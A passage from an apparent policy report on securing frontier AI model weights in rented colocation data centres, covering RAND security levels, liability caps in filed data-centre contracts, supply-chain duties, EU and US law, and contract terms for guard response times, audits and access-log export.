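| SL5 | Protection equal to that for Top Secret intelligence; an isolated network from which even approved staff can't take large amounts of data | 8 |

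Some of these measures would be difficult in a shared building even at SL3. RAND wants the developer to secure its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners, but those belong to the operator. It also recommends physical break-in tests, which a tenant can't carry out on the operator's building without permission. If the SL4 ban on third-party access includes the operator's technicians, it would rule out remote hands.

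The number of security layers can also overstate the protection if one company runs them all. For example, a dishonest manager at a company that runs the guards, card readers and cameras could weaken all three. A developer that wants independent protection should control at least one layer itself, such as the encryption keys.

RAND has since extended its security levels to the techniques that developers use to build models. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that these techniques can leak through a conversation or a visible screen, so a locked data hall protects them much less than it protects weights. They describe isolated, shielded rooms and government-standard vetting for the two highest levels. A developer that rents space should at least keep research notes and readable code away from any screen that the operator's technicians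 use.

### A purpose-built site for running models

In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet possible. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposed SL5 sites for running finished models and said people could already build them with proven technologies. The two statements are compatible because the newer design covers a much narrower task.

The proposed sites would divide their systems into strictly separate parts and connect them with data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check the most important components. The sites would run fixed software and restrict outside connections and physical access. RAND acknowledges that these constraints make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

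This design addresses Shah and Feldman's concern by giving the model its own building. It offers little help to a company that serves millions of people from rented halls near large cities. RAND recommends that others begin detailed design and prototyping, so its confidence rests on the individual technologies rather than on experience with a complete site. The report passed RAND's peer review, and RAND funded it from its own income and donations.

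### The gaps in existing standards

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, examines whether developers could use existing standards. The foundation surveyed SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001, several NIST publications and others, and found that they work well in ordinary data centres but were not designed for training frontier models.

One gap is that existing standards do not adequately protect checkpoints, which are portable copies of the model. Another is that the usual tools for inspecting network traffic may not keep up with the volume moving between GPUs. The foundation also found no common vocabulary for events such as the theft of weights, so an operator and a developer could both have incident plans but disagree about whether a missing checkpoint drive is a serious incident.

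The analysis covers only training sites with one owner and one tenant. The foundation says other ownership models complicate the problem, so its list of gaps is probably too short for a shared building. For example, the foundation recommends isolating the networks that manage servers, but a colocation tenant must also ask who else can use the network that manages the cooling.

For the near term, the foundation recommends adding AI-specific requirements to NIST's strictest general controls. The SL5 Task Force took the same approach, and NIST plans to build on its own supplement for supercomputers. This should make the eventual standards easier for auditors to combine, though all of them still need rules for a landlord's staff.

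### Disagreements about cost and feasibility

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about the measures for SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, which some considered cheap and very effective and others considered useless and harmful to normal work. Much of this disagreement may depend on whether a site serves one research team or the public.

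Training at several sites is a harder case. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft links data centres with dedicated fibre to train a model together almost in real time. Under the SL5 draft, each set of systems with access to the weights must be in one facility, and any transfer above the data limit must travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this could make such training impossible, and ask for evidence that would let them relax the rule. The developer would also have to trust guards and couriers not to lose or swap the drives.

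Suitable chips may not be ready in time either. The SL5 draft calls for accelerators that can protect the weights even if someone controls the rest of the server or attacks the hardware. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the server's main processor for part of their protection, and commercial chip makers exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want developers to negotiate with chip makers years in advance. A tenant with today's hardware has to rely more on walls, escorts and inspections.

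The analyses also differ on how much developers can do without government help. RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching SL5 would probably require help from the national security community. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether private vetting can ever be good enough, since companies can't use all the records available to a government. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme that would include personnel and facility security. Nevo was the first author of RAND's 2024 report, so his proposal does not independently confirm it.

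IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends that the US government require or encourage AI data centres to report incidents and share intelligence. This would cost far less than shielding every rack and could reveal whether tenants spy on one another.

The SL5 draft has no section on cost, so it is hard to judge whether a converted hall would be cheaper than a separate building. Prototypes may provide better figures. According to MATS, a research training programme, the SL5 team is now building mock data centres with frontier AI developers. The most useful trial for colocation would include an operator's own technicians and measure how long ordinary repairs take when every technician needs an escort.

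## Liability and duties along the chain of contracts

The draft standards bind an operator only if a law or a contract adopts them. For now, a developer in a rented building depends mostly on what its suppliers have promised to it and to each other. Some of these promises are public, because companies listed in the United States have to file important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The companies may redact sensitive terms and leave out attachments, and the missing parts often include security details.

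### What the filed contracts reveal

The most complete example is H5 Data Centers' *Master Services Agreement*, which the American operator signed with a GPU cloud, The Cloud Minders, in December 2024. H5 provides key cards for round-the-clock access and can use subcontractors for any of its services. The customer accepts that the shared parts of the building are "not secure from others with authorized access". H5 has house rules but no duty under the agreement to enforce them against other customers, so if another customer's engineer keeps trying the customer's cabinet door, the customer can complain but can't use this contract to make H5 act.

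The landlord has more duties in a lease between Applied Digital, which builds data centres, and CoreWeave. Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2025) includes the lease, under which CoreWeave rents six data halls of 25 MW each. The landlord provides 24-hour guards, key cards for the building and the halls, and video surveillance. These measures must meet the terms of an attached schedule, which Applied Digital left out of the filing.

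CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI (May 2025) and its *Master Services Agreement* with Meta (December 2023) cover the next link in the chain, between the GPU cloud and its customer. CoreWeave promises both customers physical safeguards, but the filings don't include the security standards that describe those safeguards.

| Agreement | Physical security | Liability cap | Missing from the public version |
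|---|---|---|---|
| H5–The Cloud Minders | Key cards; no assurance about shared space | 12 months' recurring charges | Prices for particular orders |
| Applied Digital–CoreWeave | Landlord provides guards, key cards and cameras | One for each side | Both amounts; the security schedule |
| CoreWeave–OpenAI | CoreWeave watches for unauthorised entry and reports it | A separate one for security breaches | Amounts; notice period; subcontractors' names; security standards |
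| CoreWeave–Meta | CoreWeave maintains physical safeguards | A separate one for privacy and security breaches | Amounts; notice period; security standards |

OpenAI and Meta, the two CoreWeave customers, define a security incident differently. For OpenAI, unauthorised entry to a subcontractor's facility associated with its confidential information is enough. For Meta, a breach of physical safeguards counts only if it amounts to an incident under privacy and security laws, or if confidential information was also accessed or lost. Those laws mostly protect personal data, so an intruder who reached the racks but apparently took nothing might not count. OpenAI's definition is much better for a developer, because copying a model may leave no trace.

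CoreWeave is also responsible to OpenAI for its subcontractors' actions as if they were its own. It needs OpenAI's approval to subcontract any material part of the service, except to its affiliates. Meta has a similar right of approval, and CoreWeave must make sure each subcontractor accepts the duties that apply to it.

It is less clear whether these terms cover the guards. The reference to subcontractors' facilities suggests that CoreWeave's landlords count as subcontractors, but a guard company works for the landlord. A developer should make sure the contract names guards, cleaners and repair contractors, whoever hires them.

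### A theft worth $78 million and a cap of $2.4 million

Suppose a tenant pays an operator $200,000 a month under terms like H5's. After a year, the operator's maximum liability is $2.4 million. A technician then steals an unencrypted copy of the tenant's model.

The tenant still has its own copy of the weights, so its loss is the business or technical lead that the theft takes away. That loss is hard to estimate and harder to prove. The cap would cover about 3% of the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train, a figure used here as a stand-in for the loss.

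The tenant might get even less:

- The cap counts only charges paid in the 12 months before the theft. After two monthly payments it would be $400,000, or about 0.5% of the loss.
- Neither side can claim lost profits or revenue under H5's agreement, even for wilful misconduct, though a court might refuse to enforce that part. Most of the harm from a stolen model would probably be of this kind.
- The customer waives nearly all other claims too, apart from service credits, which are reductions in its bill when the service falls short.

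The liability cap depends on the tenant's rent, not on the value of what the tenant keeps in the building. A tenant that pays $2,000 a month for one cabinet could keep an AI model's weights on a storage server there, and after a year the cap would be $24,000.

Large customers can negotiate better terms, such as the separate caps for security breaches in CoreWeave's agreements. If such a cap were five times the annual fees, the tenant in the example could claim up to $12 million, about 15% of the loss.

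The legal category of the theft can matter more than the size of the cap. OpenAI's agreement has no cap for gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of confidentiality. After a theft, OpenAI could argue that CoreWeave had breached confidentiality, while CoreWeave could argue that it had breached only its security standards, which would put the claim under the cap. Meta has less room to argue a breach of confidentiality, because its agreement provides that a security breach is not one.

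A successful claim is also worth only as much as the defendant can pay. H5 Data Centers signs for affiliates that each own or run one data centre, and the customer can sue only the affiliate responsible for the site. CoreWeave's lease with Applied Digital protects it better, because the landlord's parent company guarantees the landlord's duties.

### Why operators insist on a cap

If the operator in the example keeps a quarter of the rent as profit, it earns $600,000 a year from this tenant. It would need 130 years of that profit to pay for the $78 million loss. Even a 1% yearly chance of such a theft would cost it an average of $780,000 a year, which is more than its profit from the tenant.

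The operator also has little control over the size of the loss. It doesn't know which model is on the servers, and it can't check whether the tenant has encrypted the drives. If it had to pay for the whole loss, the tenant would have less reason to encrypt them. H5's customers acknowledge that the company relied on the liability limits when it set its prices, so an operator could reasonably ask for a much higher rent without them.

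These are good arguments for some cap, but a low cap weakens the operator's financial reason to prevent a theft. With a maximum payout of $2.4 million, the same 1% risk costs the operator only $24,000 a year on average, compared with $780,000 for the tenant. A $100,000 improvement that removed the risk would be a good investment for the tenant but a poor one for the operator. Possible damage to the operator's reputation narrows the gap, but only if people find out about the theft.

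The tenant should therefore specify the security measures it wants and expect to pay for them. When OpenAI asks for stricter security standards, CoreWeave treats them as a new feature and charges a price based on cost plus a margin. This seems fair, and it gives the tenant measures it can check before a theft instead of a legal claim afterwards.

### Leaving after a security failure

A tenant's right to end the contract gives the operator another reason to keep its promises, since it could lose years of rent. Under H5's terms, either side can end the contract for a serious breach if the other fails to fix it within 30 days of notice. This works for a broken camera but badly for a theft, because the operator can't get the weights back even if it repairs the lock within 30 days.

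Leaving may also be expensive. A customer that ends an H5 service early owes the monthly charge for every month left in the term. With three years left, the tenant in the example would owe $7.2 million, three times H5's maximum liability to it for the theft. The clause states no exception for a customer that leaves because of H5's own breach, so a tenant should ask for one. CoreWeave can end its lease with Applied Digital without giving a reason, but must pay all the remaining base rent.

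Moving a large cluster of servers can take months, so a developer also needs remedies it can use immediately. It should be able to shut down the servers, remove its drives and bar a particular technician or subcontractor while it investigates. After a serious security breach, it should be able to end the contract without paying an exit charge or giving the operator a chance to remedy the breach.

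The developer also needs protection in case another company stops paying the data centre. H5 may seize and sell an indebted customer's equipment. If that customer is a GPU cloud, H5 could sell servers that hold a developer's weights. CoreWeave has promised that if it ends its agreement with OpenAI over a breach by OpenAI, it will remove OpenAI's information before selling the servers, but that promise wouldn't bind a landlord that seized them. The contract with the landlord should forbid any sale until the developer has removed or destroyed the drives.

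### How a promise gets lost

A developer may be several contracts away from the people who guard its weights. TeraWulf (2025) reported that its subsidiary Akela had leased data centre property in upstate New York to the GPU cloud Fluidstack. Another TeraWulf document shows that Akela rents the land from Brookings, which rents it from Somerset. A developer that used Fluidstack's servers there would be the fifth company in the chain, not counting any hired guards.

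Financial guarantees in such a chain can leave the developer unprotected. Cooley, the law firm that advised Fluidstack, reports in its notice *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025) that Google guaranteed $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's lease obligations at the site. That guarantee protects the landlord if Fluidstack doesn't pay the rent, but it doesn't compensate a developer if a guard lets in a thief.

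Suppose a GPU cloud promises a developer, as CoreWeave promised OpenAI, to report any unauthorised entry to the facility, but rents space on H5's terms. A guard finds a stranger beside the developer's racks and escorts him out. The guard company's contract requires the guard to tell the operator's site manager, which he does. The main H5 agreement doesn't require the operator to tell customers about intruders, so the manager records the incident but doesn't tell the GPU cloud. The GPU cloud has to notify the developer only after it discovers the incident or someone tells it. Because it never learns of the incident, the developer doesn't either, even though every company has kept its contract.

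The developer can't easily make a claim against the operator directly. Under H5 Data Centers' terms, a customer's clients must accept the customer's restrictions and obligations but can't claim services or credits from H5, and no outside party can enforce the agreement. If a client sues H5 over the customer's use of the services, the customer must pay for H5's defence. The GPU cloud, as the customer, would therefore have a financial reason to discourage its client from suing the operator.

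The solution is a clause that each company must put in its contract with the next, down to the guard company.

| Part of the clause | What it should require | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff screening | The same checks for everyone with access to the halls, including agency guards and temporary cover | The guard company sends an unvetted replacement for a night shift |
| Notice of subcontractors | The name and task of each company before its staff get access, and a right to object | The developer approves the landlord but never hears of its guards |
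| Incident notice | Reports of suspected as well as confirmed intrusions, sent to the developer and the GPU cloud together; preservation of evidence | A manager keeps a report that looks unimportant |
| Direct rights | The developer can enforce these duties against the operator, even if the GPU cloud becomes insolvent | The only company the developer can sue has no money |

Deadlines, audit rights and access to logs belong in the same clause. An operator may reasonably object that it can't run different screening rules for every tenant in a shared hall. It could apply the strictest tenant's rules to all staff there, or allow only staff screened under those rules into that tenant's cage.

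Direct rights are the hardest part to obtain, because they expose the operator to claims from a company that pays it nothing. Property finance offers a model. In the Applied Digital lease, the landlord rents the land from an affiliate, and the affiliate also signs an agreement directly with CoreWeave. Such an agreement is usually meant to let the tenant stay if the landlord loses its own lease. A developer could ask for a similar direct agreement with the operator, limited to a few security duties.

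A developer with a long contract may not have to wait until it ends to ask for this. Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2026) reports that in March 2026, while CoreWeave was refinancing debt, Applied Digital signed new agreements to strengthen the tenants' credit under two of its leases to CoreWeave. If the parties can revise financial terms partway through a lease, they can also revise security terms. The developer has the best chance when the GPU cloud needs something from it, such as a renewal.

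### Disclosing the neighbours

Operators hold much of the information a tenant needs to judge the risk from its neighbours. H5 Data Centers can require a customer to name every client with equipment in its space, but the customer has no matching right to ask who rents the space next door.

Other tenants have good reasons to remain anonymous. Flexential told Data Center Dynamics in 2021 that it doesn't talk about some of its clients, to avoid attracting sophisticated attackers. AI developers want the same protection. Under the terms of OpenAI's agreement with CoreWeave, even the agreement's existence was confidential, and Meta's agreement generally forbids CoreWeave to comment on it. A developer that demands a list of its neighbours is therefore asking them to give up confidentiality that it also wants.

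H5's terms allow it to describe a customer's presence in the data centre in its marketing, so an outsider could learn from a brochure where the customer's servers are. The customer, however, isn't told who is in the next cage. Before signing, a developer should strike out the clause that gives H5 this marketing right.

A fair compromise would be for the operator to disclose the security-relevant category of each neighbour's ownership without naming the neighbour. Categories could include companies controlled from a country that the developer considers hostile, and direct competitors. For the second category, the operator could adapt the definition in CoreWeave's lease, which covers any company that CoreWeave lists as a competitor in its recent financial filings, plus a limited number that it names separately. The lease uses this list to determine who may take over as landlord, but an operator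 could use a similar one to answer yes or no when a tenant asks whether any neighbour is a competitor.

In a hall with only two tenants, even a vague category may reveal who the other tenant is. The category also describes the company that signed the contract, which may not be the one using the space. H5 lets customers resell colocation to their own clients, and CoreWeave's lease has terms for customers who install equipment in its halls. The operator should therefore ask about these clients too, and an independent auditor could check the operator's answers without passing on the names.

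The developer also needs notice of changes in who its neighbours are or who owns them. A neighbour may be sold, or the operator may move the developer to another part of the building. H5's customers agree to cooperate with such a move when it becomes necessary, and H5 can transfer the contract to a buyer of its business without notice. Notice is of little use unless the developer can respond, so it should come with a choice of stronger walls, a move to another hall or an exit without charge. A veto over new tenants would be excessive, because it would let one customer decide whom the operator may do business with.

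An exclusive hall avoids much of the problem, because the developer doesn't need the names of neighbours who can't enter the room, and the operator doesn't have to disclose them. The contract should forbid the GPU cloud from letting anyone else into the hall, and it still has to cover the corridors and shared plant. A whole hall may cost too much for a company that needs only a few racks, so disclosing the neighbours' ownership categories instead of their names is more realistic.

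### What the law requires now

In the European Union, the developer has a duty to protect the weights even if it rents the building. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Developers can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply. Those who sign its safety and security chapter set a security goal that covers insiders. The recommended measures include background checks on employees and contractors who might get access to unreleased weights, limits on who can enter data centres, and regular inspections for unauthorised people and devices. A developer that rents space can't carry out all of these itself, so it has to obtain the rest by contract.

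California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a transparency law. Large frontier developers must publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. But unauthorised access to weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer might not have to report that its model was copied.

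New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also applies to large developers and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither state law makes a colocation operator responsible for a tenant's weights, so a developer that wants to learn of an intrusion in time still needs the operator to agree by contract to report it.

The EU's NIS2 directive, a set of rules on critical infrastructure that member states apply through their own laws, covers companies that provide data centre and cloud services. These companies must manage the risks from their staff and suppliers, and send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. They must also tell customers, where appropriate, if the incident is likely to affect the service. Copying weights without interrupting the service may not trigger this duty to tell customers, so it is more important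 that the contract requires it.

Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024. This gives operators more government support in an emergency, but it doesn't give tenants a right to inspect the locks or to be told about an intruder.

### The abandoned US export rule

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which for the first time placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under US export controls. According to Shah and Feldman, the framework restricted where companies could store weights and required data centres to use certain safeguards, including keeping the weights on separate servers from other companies' data.

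This would mainly have helped cloud customers, since a colocation tenant could meet the requirement with a cabinet in a shared row.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Shah and Feldman describe the rule as effectively dead, along with a 2024 proposal to require cloud companies to verify who uses their servers to train AI. Under that proposal, a cloud company would have learned more about its own customers, but an operator would not have had to tell one tenant about another.

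## Contract terms for response times, audit rights and log export

The laws on AI security and data centres don't specify how quickly a guard must reach a developer's cage, what the developer may inspect or which records it should receive, so the developer has to negotiate all three. Operators already offer some terms on each, but usually less than a tenant with valuable weights needs.

### What operators promise about speed

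Equinix has no fixed turnaround time for remote hands. The wait depends on the site's opening hours, its workload and how complicated the job is. A tenant can pay extra for an urgent order, but Equinix may propose a different time. Trouble tickets take priority over all other requests. Equinix accepts them only when a service has failed or got worse, so a broken seal on a running server probably wouldn't qualify.

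Some operators advertise much firmer times. UnitedLayer's *Smart Hands* promises a response within 15 minutes anywhere in the world. Digita's *Remote hands response time benchmarks* treats 15 to 30 minutes as the practical limit for customers such as banks and broadcasters. Both are marketing pages, and a "response" may mean only that someone has read the order. More usefully, Digita says that a credible promise defines which events start and stop the clock, and separates emergencies from ordinary requests.

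Equinix's *Maintenance and Support* covers a managed cloud service, where Equinix runs the platform itself. For the most urgent failures, it sets a response time of under 15 minutes and a repair time of under four hours, with a target of 95% for both. Such times are harder to promise for colocation, because a technician has to be free in the right building.

Promises about guards and badges are vaguer. Cologix staff monitor alarmed doors remotely, but the company's guide sets no deadline for anyone to arrive or for telling customers about a breach. Cologix expects tenants to use its portal to remove access for people who leave, and accepts no liability if they don't. It may cancel a badge after 12 months without use, and Equinix also deactivates access after a year. These rules remove forgotten badges, but they don't stop someone the tenant has just dismissed from using theirs.

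Operators have understandable reasons to avoid fixed response times. The same guards protect the whole building, two alarms can sound at once, and most alarms are false. It also costs more to guarantee a response time at 3 am on a public holiday than on a weekday afternoon.

### When a guard arrives in time

To detect a forcible attack early and delay it until guards can respond, as NPSA advises, a site has to meet a simple timing condition:

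time to detect + time to verify + time to arrive < time the barriers hold

The clock starts when the intruder begins to attack the first barrier. Verification is the control room's check that the alarm is real.

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that a cage keeps an intruder out for 4 minutes. The sensor takes 1 minute to raise the alarm, the control room takes 2 minutes to check the camera, and a guard takes 5 minutes to arrive. The guard gets there after 8 minutes, when the intruder has been inside for 4.

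| Change | Guard arrives after | Barriers hold for | Gap closed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 minutes | 4 minutes | No |
| Instant detection | 0 + 2 + 5 = 7 minutes | 4 minutes | No |
| Guard leaves at the alarm, during the camera check | 1 + 5 = 6 minutes | 4 minutes | No |
| Guard is 2 minutes away | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 minutes | 4 minutes | No |
| Guard is 2 minutes away and leaves at the alarm | 1 + 2 = 3 minutes | 4 minutes | Yes |
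| Stronger cage | 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 minutes | 9 minutes | Yes |

Better sensors and cameras alone can't get a guard to the cage in time, because the guard's journey takes longer than the barriers hold. Even a guard who arrived at the 5-minute limit in the SL5 draft would be too late for this cage. The tenant needs either a nearby guard who sets off immediately or a cage that holds for more than 8 minutes.

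Staffing a guard post around the clock takes 168 staff hours a week, so it makes more sense for a large hall than for one cage. A stronger cage is mostly a one-off cost, and it still works when the guard is dealing with another alarm. The tenant should ask for test results showing how long the door, lock and walls withstand particular tools. It should then plan around the time for the easiest way in, because a strong door doesn't help if an intruder can crawl under the floor in a minute.

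The time an intruder needs to open a cabinet and pull out a drive also adds to the time available to respond. If guards can stop the intruder at the exit, the walk out of the building adds more. That extra time helps only against theft, because an intruder who came to plant a device will already have done so.

The timing condition doesn't help against a technician whose card opens the door, because he faces no delay and sets off no alarm. To guard against him, the tenant needs to receive door records promptly and be able to shut down its servers remotely.

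### Four deadlines and how to test them

The first deadline is for the guards. With the changes in the example, the clause could read:

> When the cage alarm sounds, a guard leaves immediately and reaches the cage within two minutes. The control room checks the camera while the guard is on the way. The operator sends the tenant both times within 24 hours.

Response time is measured from the log entry for the alarm to the log entry for the guard's card at a reader by the cage. The operator should measure it for every alarm, including false ones, which serve as free drills. Four planned drills a year would give the tenant little evidence, because guards who arrive late for one alarm in five would still have a 41% chance of passing all four.

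Remote hands need a different approach, because speed can make a forged order more dangerous. A technician under pressure to start within 15 minutes has a reason to skip the call-back. The clock should start only after that call, and the fast service should cover only tasks that are unlikely to expose the weights:

> Once a second person at the tenant confirms an emergency order by phone, a technician starts within 15 minutes. Emergency tasks are disconnecting a network cable, switching off a server, photographing a seal and watching the cage until help arrives. Other work needs an appointment.

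The tenant compares the time of the confirming call with the time the technician first scans a card at the cage. A 15-minute response may be impossible at a site without overnight staff, and the tenant should know that before signing the contract.

Cancelling access should be easier than granting it. If someone cancels the wrong badge, an engineer may have to wait at the entrance, but a badge left active can let in a person with a grievance. One authorised person should therefore be able to cancel access alone, while restoring it should take two:

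The operator cancels a person's cards, PINs, biometric records and portal logins within 15 minutes of a request, at any hour. It tells the tenant whether that person is in the building. The same deadline applies when one of the operator's own staff or contractors loses permission to enter the tenant's space.

The tenant can test this by cancelling a spare card and trying it 15 minutes later. It should try every door, because some access systems keep a copy of the permission list at each door and don't update all the copies at once.

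For incident notice, the wording of the trigger matters more than the number of hours. If the clock starts only when the operator confirms a breach, an investigation can postpone the call indefinitely. The late password resets at GDS and ST Telemedia and the late news of C I Host's robbery are good reasons to avoid this. A better clause is:

> The operator phones the tenant within one hour of first suspecting unauthorised access to the tenant's space, its equipment or the systems that control entry to them. This includes failed attempts, missing keys and stolen portal logins. The operator sends a written account within 24 hours.

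Early reports will often be wrong, and operators may object to the deadline for that reason, but an early warning lets the tenant withhold encryption keys while the operator investigates. To check that the operator met the deadline, the tenant compares the time of the call with the first entry in the operator's incident record, so it needs a right to see that record.

EU law helps a tenant justify asking for prompt notice when physical access is compromised. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024), which adds detail to NIS2, treats compromised physical access to a data centre as a significant incident even if no service fails. An operator covered by the regulation already has to recognise such incidents quickly to warn the authorities in time, so phoning the affected tenant as well adds little work.

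### What operators let tenants check

Operators readily share audit documents. At Iron Mountain, a records-storage company that also runs data centres, a customer's administrator can request the available reports by opening a ticket. Cologix puts its SOC, PCI, health-privacy and ISO 27001 reports in its customer portal. Because such certificates have limits, a tenant with valuable weights also needs to inspect its own arrangements.

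It should start before signing. Besides the full audit reports, it should ask for:

- the plan of the cage, including the spaces above and below it;
- the number of guards on each shift and the times they took to reach recent alarms;
- a list of everyone who would hold a key or card to the space, by job and employer;
- a sample of the log export and a still image from the door camera.

NPSA also recommends visiting the site and suggests that tenants discuss adding their own detection at the rack, room or hall. The visit is a good time to settle where those sensors would go.

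### Article 30 of the EU's financial rules

Banks have faced a similar problem for longer. They rely on outside companies for computing, but their regulators still hold them responsible. Article 30 of the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) lists what banks, insurers and other financial companies must include in their contracts with technology suppliers, with stricter terms for services that support "critical or important functions".

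| Requirement in Article 30 | Equivalent for a developer's cage |
|---|---|
| Precise performance targets | Deadlines for guards, technicians and cancelled badges |
| Help after an incident, free or at a price agreed beforehand | Footage, records and staff time at a fixed price |
| Access, inspection and audit by the customer or someone it appoints | Inspection of the cage, the route to it and the related records |
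| Other forms of assurance where an audit would affect other clients' rights | An independent auditor for shared areas and records |
| Participation in simulated attacks on the customer | Tests of guards, escorts and remote hands |
| A transition period when the contract ends | Time to move the servers and remove every drive |

The first three rows of the table cover much of what a developer needs. The audit right is particularly strong because Article 30 calls for "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit", which other contract terms may not impede. The customer can also copy relevant documents on site if they are critical to the supplier's operations.

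Under Article 29 of DORA, a financial company must also consider whether a long or complex chain of subcontractors would stop it from monitoring the service. A developer that rents from a GPU cloud in someone else's building should consider the same question.

Suppliers find the word "unrestricted" hard to accept. In *DORA 134*, a question submitted in November 2024 to EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions supervisor, the questioner called the wording "very troublesome". Finnish law prevents telecom operators from giving customers some of the access that DORA appears to require, and wide access could also threaten privacy and security. EIOPA rejected the question because its service doesn't handle challenges to the law itself.

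The objection is reasonable in a shared building, because a bank's auditor with access to all the operator's records could learn which other tenants rent space there and when their staff visit. The best answer is Article 30's provision for other forms of assurance, which lets the customer have its facts checked without seeing other tenants' records.

### Whether Article 30 reaches colocation

DORA defines the services it covers as digital and data services, a definition that fits floor space, power and guards poorly. But the EU's rules for the register that financial companies must keep of these contracts suggest a wider reading. CMS's *EU’s final ITS version extends the scope of ICT services* reports that the rules list facilities and hosting as a type of service, along with energy, cooling and physical security.

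A law firm asked the European Banking Authority whether that type falls within DORA's definition. In July 2025 the authority rejected the question as outside the scope of its question service. A year earlier, it had said that the definition is intentionally broad.

In November 2025 the EU's three financial supervisors named the technology suppliers they consider critical to the financial sector, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) notes that the 19 companies include data centre providers. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* lists Equinix's company for Europe, the Middle East and Africa among them and describes its business as data centres and colocation.

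DORA therefore applies to at least one large colocation operator, Equinix. It is less certain that Article 30 covers every contract for a cage, because Equinix also sells managed services that fit the definition more easily. A bank that rents a cage for an important system would be wise to assume that Article 30 covers its contract.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) gives an AI developer no rights, because the developer isn't a financial company. But the developer can cite DORA when negotiating with a data centre operator, since an operator that lets a bank inspect one hall can't easily claim that inspections are impossible in the next. A developer that sells an important service to banks may also have to accept audits itself, which gives it a practical reason to want the same terms from the operator.

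The Commission's NIS2 regulation applies more directly to colocation but is weaker. It covers data centre and cloud providers, and requires them to include incident notice, background checks and rules for subcontractors in their supplier contracts "where appropriate". The provider can choose between a right to audit the supplier and a right to receive audit reports, so a GPU cloud could comply without inspecting the building it rents.

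### An audit clause for a shared building

A workable clause gives up unlimited access in return for a few rights that the operator can't easily delay:

The tenant may inspect its space, the route to it and the records about it twice a year, once by appointment and once without notice. After a suspected intrusion, it may inspect within 24 hours. An inspector who arrives without notice shows identification and a signed authorisation, and begins work within 30 minutes. The operator corrects serious faults within 30 days.

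The 30-minute limit is measurable. It gives the operator time to find an escort but little time to repair a door or rewrite a visitor record. The tenant should name its inspectors in advance so the operator can check who they are. Otherwise, an impostor could use the inspection right to get in.

An inspection shows whether the rules exist and the equipment works, but the tenant has to run tests to find out whether people follow the rules. It could send a visitor whose ID doesn't match the booking, have an escorted contractor walk away from the escort, or submit a remote-hands order without the confirming call. The tenant can also base tests on the operator's own rules. For example, Cologix forbids technicians to plug USB sticks into its devices, even to download a customer's files, so a tenant there could ask a technician to do this and see whether the technician refuses.

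A surprise test can go wrong if a guard thinks it is a real attack. One senior manager at the operator should know the date, and the tester should carry a letter with that manager's phone number. The tests should involve no force and stay away from other tenants' equipment. If a guard fails, the operator should improve training rather than automatically dismiss the guard, or staff will have a reason to hide mistakes.

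After an incident, the tenant needs to see the records, copy them before they are overwritten, and speak to the staff involved. The operator should preserve evidence at once, even if it disputes the tenant's right to see it. The contract should set the price of the operator's help, with no charge if the operator caused the incident.

Other tenants' privacy matters most in the shared areas. An independent auditor can check the full visitor list for the hall and tell the developer which entries were irregular, using code numbers instead of names. DORA lets the smallest financial companies rely on an auditor that the supplier appoints, but a developer should insist on choosing the auditor, or at least on a veto, because the auditor may be investigating the operator's own staff.

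### What an access report contains

Equinix gives tenants a fair amount of information, but mostly in reports after the fact. According to Equinix's *Report Center*, a technician has to collect the data for each cage access report, and Equinix charges half an hour of remote-hands time for it. Weekly reports would use 26 hours a year and daily reports more than 180. Even with daily reports, a tenant would learn of an entry hours after it happened.

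Two other reports are free and worth scheduling. One lists the visitors who signed in with security, and the other lists changes to the tenant's access list. They arrive as spreadsheet or CSV files, which software can read, but the portal deletes them after seven days. Changing or cancelling a schedule affects everyone who receives the report, so a dishonest administrator could cut off a colleague's copy. The tenant should therefore set its own reminder for when each report is due.

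Lumen's *Creating a request for a badge holder report* describes a similar process, in which the customer picks a date range, submits a request and downloads the report when it is ready. This is good enough for an annual review but much less useful while someone is still at the rack.

Operators are more cautious about live data because it exposes their own staff. Equinix's *Can I deploy my own CCTV security equipment or biometric reader* explains that a tenant's cameras and readers give the tenant personal data about Equinix's employees, which the tenant then has legal duties to protect. A live connection to the access system could also give an attacker another way in.

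Both problems have practical solutions. The operator can replace each employee's name with a fixed staff number and reveal the name only after an incident. It can also copy the records to a separate server that sends them out and accepts no commands from the tenant. The export should contain only events at the tenant's own doors and anonymous entries for shared doors.

### The records to export

| Record | Fields | What it can reveal |
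|---|---|---|
| Door events | Door, card or staff number, time opened, time closed | Entry without approval; a door left open |
| Denied entries | Door, card number, time, reason | Someone trying cards or doors |
| Visitors | Name, employer, host, booking number, times in and out | A guest who stayed after the host left |
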